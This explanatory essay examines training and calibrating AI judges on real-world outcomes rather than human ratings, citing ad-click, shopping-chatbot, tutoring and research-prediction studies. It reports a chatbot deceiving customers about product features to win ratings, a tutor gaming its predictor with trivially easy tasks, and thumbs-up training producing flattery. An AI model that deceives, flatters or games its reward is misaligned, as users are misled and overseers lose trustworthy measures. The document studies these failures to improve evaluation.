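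The delay before outcomes are measured matters most when a change affects quality. Facebook randomly chose a group of users and switched off the parts of its ranking system that limited clickbait and other low-quality content for them. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A developer who calibrated a judge on the first month's activity would have taught it to reward clickbait. Waiting two years isn't practical for AI systems, because developers will have replaced the system by then. The outcomes they have will usually come from an older system, so they need to keep testing whether the calibration transfers to the current one.

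*Dear Algo* (2026) argues that a judge's validation applies only to the complete set-up, including the model version, prompt, rubric, scale and threshold. When a developer moves to a newer judge model, even a better one, the old conversion from scores to outcomes may no longer hold. It may also fail when users change, for example by bringing harder problems once they trust the system. A developer can detect both kinds of drift by regularly measuring a fresh batch of outcomes and repeating the residual test.

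The users who are followed up also have to be representative. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a curve to an unrepresentative sample of comparisons, in which one answer won only 30% of the time when its true win rate was about 51%, and the resulting estimate was 14 points too low. For the same reason, a curve fitted to the 60 matchmaking conversations without reweighting would predict a sale in about 40% of ordinary conversations, when the true rate is 0.5%.

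Missing outcomes can be a bigger problem than a small sample. Suppose the developer in the invented example had contacted 200 of B's users, and the 100 in the table were the ones who replied. B's success rate among all 200 would be 24% if none of the others succeeded and 74% if all of them did. Contacting thousands more users wouldn't narrow that range if still only half replied. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, only about 40% of patients answered the phone. Outcomes that software records automatically, such as whether a program still runs a month later, largely avoid this problem because they don't depend on users replying.

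Even with complete and representative outcomes, detecting small differences between systems takes many cases. For success rates near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points requires about 390 users per system. A difference of 5 points requires about 1,570, and a difference of 2 points about 9,800. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.57 with outcomes would reduce the 9,800 to about 6,600, and one with a correlation of 0.27 would reduce it only to about 9,100.

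Landesberg and Narayan also work out how to divide a fixed budget between scores and outcomes. If $n$ is the number of scores and $m$ the number of outcomes, the best ratio is

$$\frac{m}{n}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a score}}{\text{cost of an outcome}}}\times\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance from calibration}}{\text{variance from evaluation}}},$$

where both variances are per case. In their benchmark, a GPT-5 label cost about 16 times as much as a cheap score, and the formula recommends labelling about 17% of cases, well above the 5% behind their headline result. If following up a user cost 5,000 times as much as a score and the variances stayed the same, the best share would be about 1%. A developer scoring 10,000 answers should then follow up about 100 users, which is enough to catch a failure as large as system B's most of the time, but not to choose between two systems that differ by 2 points.

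## Can judges be trained on outcomes instead of opinions?

Developers can train judges on outcomes with the same methods they use for ratings. The few judges trained this way usually predict the outcome they were trained on better than models without this training. But that outcome is normally something quick to collect, such as a click or a benchmark score. There is very little evidence on whether these judges pick the systems that leave people better off.

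### The same model with different labels

To train a reward model on outcomes, the developer keeps the same model and formula but picks the winner of each pair based on results. The gap between two scores then gives the probability that one output works better than the other, instead of the probability that a person prefers it.

Training a judge on outcomes can change what it rewards, which calibration can't do. In the substance-and-polish example, a judge fitted to ratings reaches a correlation of only 0.57 with the outcome, no matter how many ratings it is trained on. A judge fitted to outcomes would learn that polish doesn't improve them, and with enough data its correlation would reach 0.80.

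### Clicks on advertisements

Advertising researchers have trained models on outcomes for years, because every ad has a click rate (the share of views that lead to a click). The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes a 2020 system that learned to rewrite ads from pairs of texts whose click rates differed by more than 10%.

Meta tested the approach on a large scale in 2024. Facebook has a tool in which a language model suggests variations of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chooses which to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a new model, AdLlama, for this tool. Advertisers had often run several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same image, title and targeting. The researchers paired these texts, labeled the one with the higher click rate as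 the winner, and trained a reward model on the pairs. A model trained to predict click rates from single texts was worse at ranking similar texts. The researchers then trained AdLlama to write texts that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for length because the texts otherwise grew too long.

A ten-week trial randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (interval about 1% to 13%).

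The trial is good evidence that training on past clicks can produce more clicks. It doesn't show that outcomes are a better target than opinions, because the comparison model hadn't been trained on ratings. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations. Facebook favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may come from giving it more to choose from.

### Feedback after the consequences

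Developers who have no record of outcomes can still ask for ratings once the user knows how things turned out. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them, for example to find a television with 8K resolution.

The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings they gave after learning whether their purchase met their needs. A language model simulated the customers, their purchases and their ratings, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a customer that two products had 8K resolution.

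Liang and colleagues then tested the two versions on 200 real people, assigned at random. They scored buying nothing as 0, buying an unsuitable product as −1, and buying a suitable one as up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
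| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback, because the chatbots differed mainly in when their training ratings were given. A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have found the two chatbots about equally good.

The later ratings are still opinions, but the customers no longer had to guess whether the product was suitable. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the AI system simulates the consequences itself, provided the simulation ignores what the chatbot told the customer. Raising false hopes then doesn't improve the chatbot's ratings. But if the simulation wrongly predicts that a medicine will work, a health chatbot would still learn to recommend it. It is also much harder to simulate whether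 a patient recovers than whether a television has 8K resolution.

### A tutor trained on predicted answers

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) used simulated outcomes to train a maths tutor. A separate model predicted from the conversation whether the student would answer correctly in the next turn. Given one turn that led to a correct answer and one that didn't, this model gave the first the higher probability 76% of the time.

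The researchers collected several possible tutor messages for each point in a conversation. Each message got a score

$$s=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)r,$$

where $y$ is the predicted probability of a correct answer, $r$ is GPT-4o's mark on a teaching rubric (from 0 to 1), and $\lambda$ was 0.5. They trained a small open model on 9,662 pairs of messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1. The average predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% after the trained tutor's messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors. The trained tutor's rubric marks were about as high as GPT-4o's.

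However, no real students were tutored. Even in the original conversations, GPT-3.5 had played the students. The same predictor supplied the training target and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from messages that the predictor scores too highly. Two university students ranked the messages by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average they favoured the trained tutor, but their rankings hardly agreed with each other (0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement).

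The tutor raised its predicted success rate mainly by setting smaller tasks. In one conversation about the profit on strawberries, GPT-4o gave half the solution and asked for the total profit, with a predicted success rate of 59%. The trained tutor asked for 50 divided by 2, which raised the predicted rate to 84%. Breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, but a tutor could also score well by never asking anything difficult. The rubric half of the score should limit this. That matters because the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial raised practice scores but lowered exam scores.

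### Which research idea will work?

Research ideas allow a closer comparison between people and models, because someone can carry out an idea and measure how well it works. Predicting which ideas will work would also be useful. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that AI agents running experiments spend much of their time and computing power on ideas they later discard.

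People find these predictions hard. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned research idea about language models, spending an average of 103 hours on it. An AI system had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Expert reviewers had rated the ideas beforehand, and a second group rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

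| Average rating (of 10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and ended up slightly behind the human ones, though that final difference could be chance. Reviewers who read only the proposal often assumed that the method would work, while the second group could see whether it had. Some AI ideas also included large studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those ideas out didn't change the conclusions.

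Effectiveness ratings given before and after the ideas were tested had a correlation of only 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be moderate. The later ratings are still opinions, although they take the results into account.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, labelling the idea that did better on most benchmarks as the winner. They tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each including an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The system could search older papers. An answer counted as correct only if the system picked the winner with the ideas shown in both orders, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

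Training raised accuracy from about 51% to 77%. The researchers also gave 45 pairs to 25 experts, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The seven-pair difference could be chance, but the experts had an easier test because they saw each pair in only one order. Even the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, averaged 60%.

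The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%. GPT-4.1 may therefore have already learned a good deal about which methods work, and needed training on outcomes to use that information. This is desirable in a strong judge, and labels based on outcomes don't reward it for copying people's mistakes.

The model could instead have learned shortcuts, such as always preferring the more complicated idea. Wen and colleagues tested 289 possible shortcuts. The model's accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser, so shortcuts probably explain only part of the result. Wen and colleagues didn't train a second model on experts' opinions of the same ideas, which would have shown directly how much the choice of training target matters.

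A follow-up suggests that even a small model can learn the task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public benchmark rankings. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on most of them got 77.1% of the test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. One version of the small model also scored 67.5% on Wen's test set. But that version's stated reasons were poor. It often said an idea was better because it was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

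### Late, noisy and hard to attribute

Research ideas are a convenient case because thousands of papers already record the results. For most uses of AI, a developer would have to wait for outcomes, and luck would strongly affect each one.

Even clicks are noisy. Suppose two ads have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%. After 1,000 views each, the better ad is ahead only about 60% of the time, and after 10,000 views each, about 79%. Facebook can show an ad thousands of times, but a chatbot usually gives each answer to only one person.

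Noise of this kind averages out over many cases, while a bias that raters share doesn't. The invented example gives a rough idea of how many cases that takes. Suppose the judge must work out the weights of $k$ unrelated qualities by ordinary regression, and only substance affects the outcome. If $\rho$ is the correlation between substance and the outcome, then the number of outcomes at which the judge overtakes a perfect copy of the raters is about

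$$n \approx \frac{k}{\rho^2}.$$

With 1,000 qualities, the judge needs about 1,600 outcomes if the correlation is 0.8 and about 11,000 if it is 0.3. The results with GPT-4.1 suggest that a judge that starts from a capable language model may need far fewer.

It is also hard to know which reply led to the outcome. If a programmer gets 20 replies while fixing a bug, and all of them matter equally, a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome for the whole session falls to 0.18 for a single reply. A judge trained on single replies would need about 31,000 outcomes. Scoring whole sessions avoids this problem, but the developer can't use those scores to find out which replies helped.

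A judge trained on ordinary records may learn to recognise faults that are easy to fix instead of good help, and more data won't remove this confounding. Meta reduced the problem by comparing different texts for the same ad, although the texts may still have reached different people. An assistant's developer could randomly vary the answers given to similar users and train the judge on the differences in their outcomes.

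### When the outcome is another surrogate

Clicks and votes are plentiful and quick to collect, but they are surrogates too. Jiang and colleagues say that advertisers want purchases rather than clicks, but that purchases were too rare to train on. A developer could still train on clicks and count purchases in the final trial, which only needs to show whether one group bought more than the other.

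Answers can also attract engagement for qualities other than usefulness. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Because popular questions attract more votes, they ranked answers by votes only against other answers to the same question. Four model judges then ranked a sample of the answers, and their average correlations with the vote rankings ranged from −0.13 to 0.18. A simple predictor, fitted to real votes using scores for each answer's logic, emotion and expression, reached a correlation of 0.36.

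So training on votes helps to predict votes. But when the researchers asked models to write more engaging answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real votes went more to emotional and memorable answers, and slightly less to those with more explicit reasoning. A judge trained on votes could therefore learn to mark down the reasoning that someone needs in order to check medical advice. (The study didn't measure whether any of the answers helped.)

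Votes also differ from what people say they prefer. When Zhang and colleagues asked 100 people which of two answers they would like or endorse, the models' unedited answers beat matched answers from the sites about 60% of the time. Neither votes nor stated preferences can show which answers were more useful, and a judge trained on either would reproduce its bias.

The same risk appeared with GPT-4o, when a training signal from thumbs-up clicks contributed to flattery. Someone who is upset may keep talking to a chatbot for hours without feeling any better. For such users, training on conversation length would be worse than training on careful ratings.

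### Work unlike the training data

A judge trained on the outcomes of past systems may not recognise what makes a new one good. Mule and colleagues tested their model on newer benchmarks outside language processing, in areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7%, almost the same as GPT-5's. The new test also included pairs with nearly equal results, which the original had left out, so unfamiliar subjects may explain only part of the fall.

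Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 unpublished pairs, each comparing a new idea with an existing method, and it was right on 21 (63.6%). That is encouraging, but with so few pairs it could be luck. Meta's trial is better evidence that a judge trained on outcomes can still be useful when its inputs change somewhat. Its reward model was trained on ads written by people, and its scores were still useful for training a model to write new ones.

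The need to judge new systems is a reason to keep collecting outcomes after training, and Jiang and colleagues suggest using the results of AI-written ads in further rounds of training. Judges trained on ratings also have to evaluate new systems, so this need isn't a reason to prefer opinions.

Even training on fresh outcomes may not improve a model's best ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically carried out a model's ideas for improving language-model training, then used the measured results as the reward. The model's average idea got better, but its best ideas didn't, because it settled on simple ones. A better average may be of little use to a research team, which can discard the failures and keep the one idea that works.
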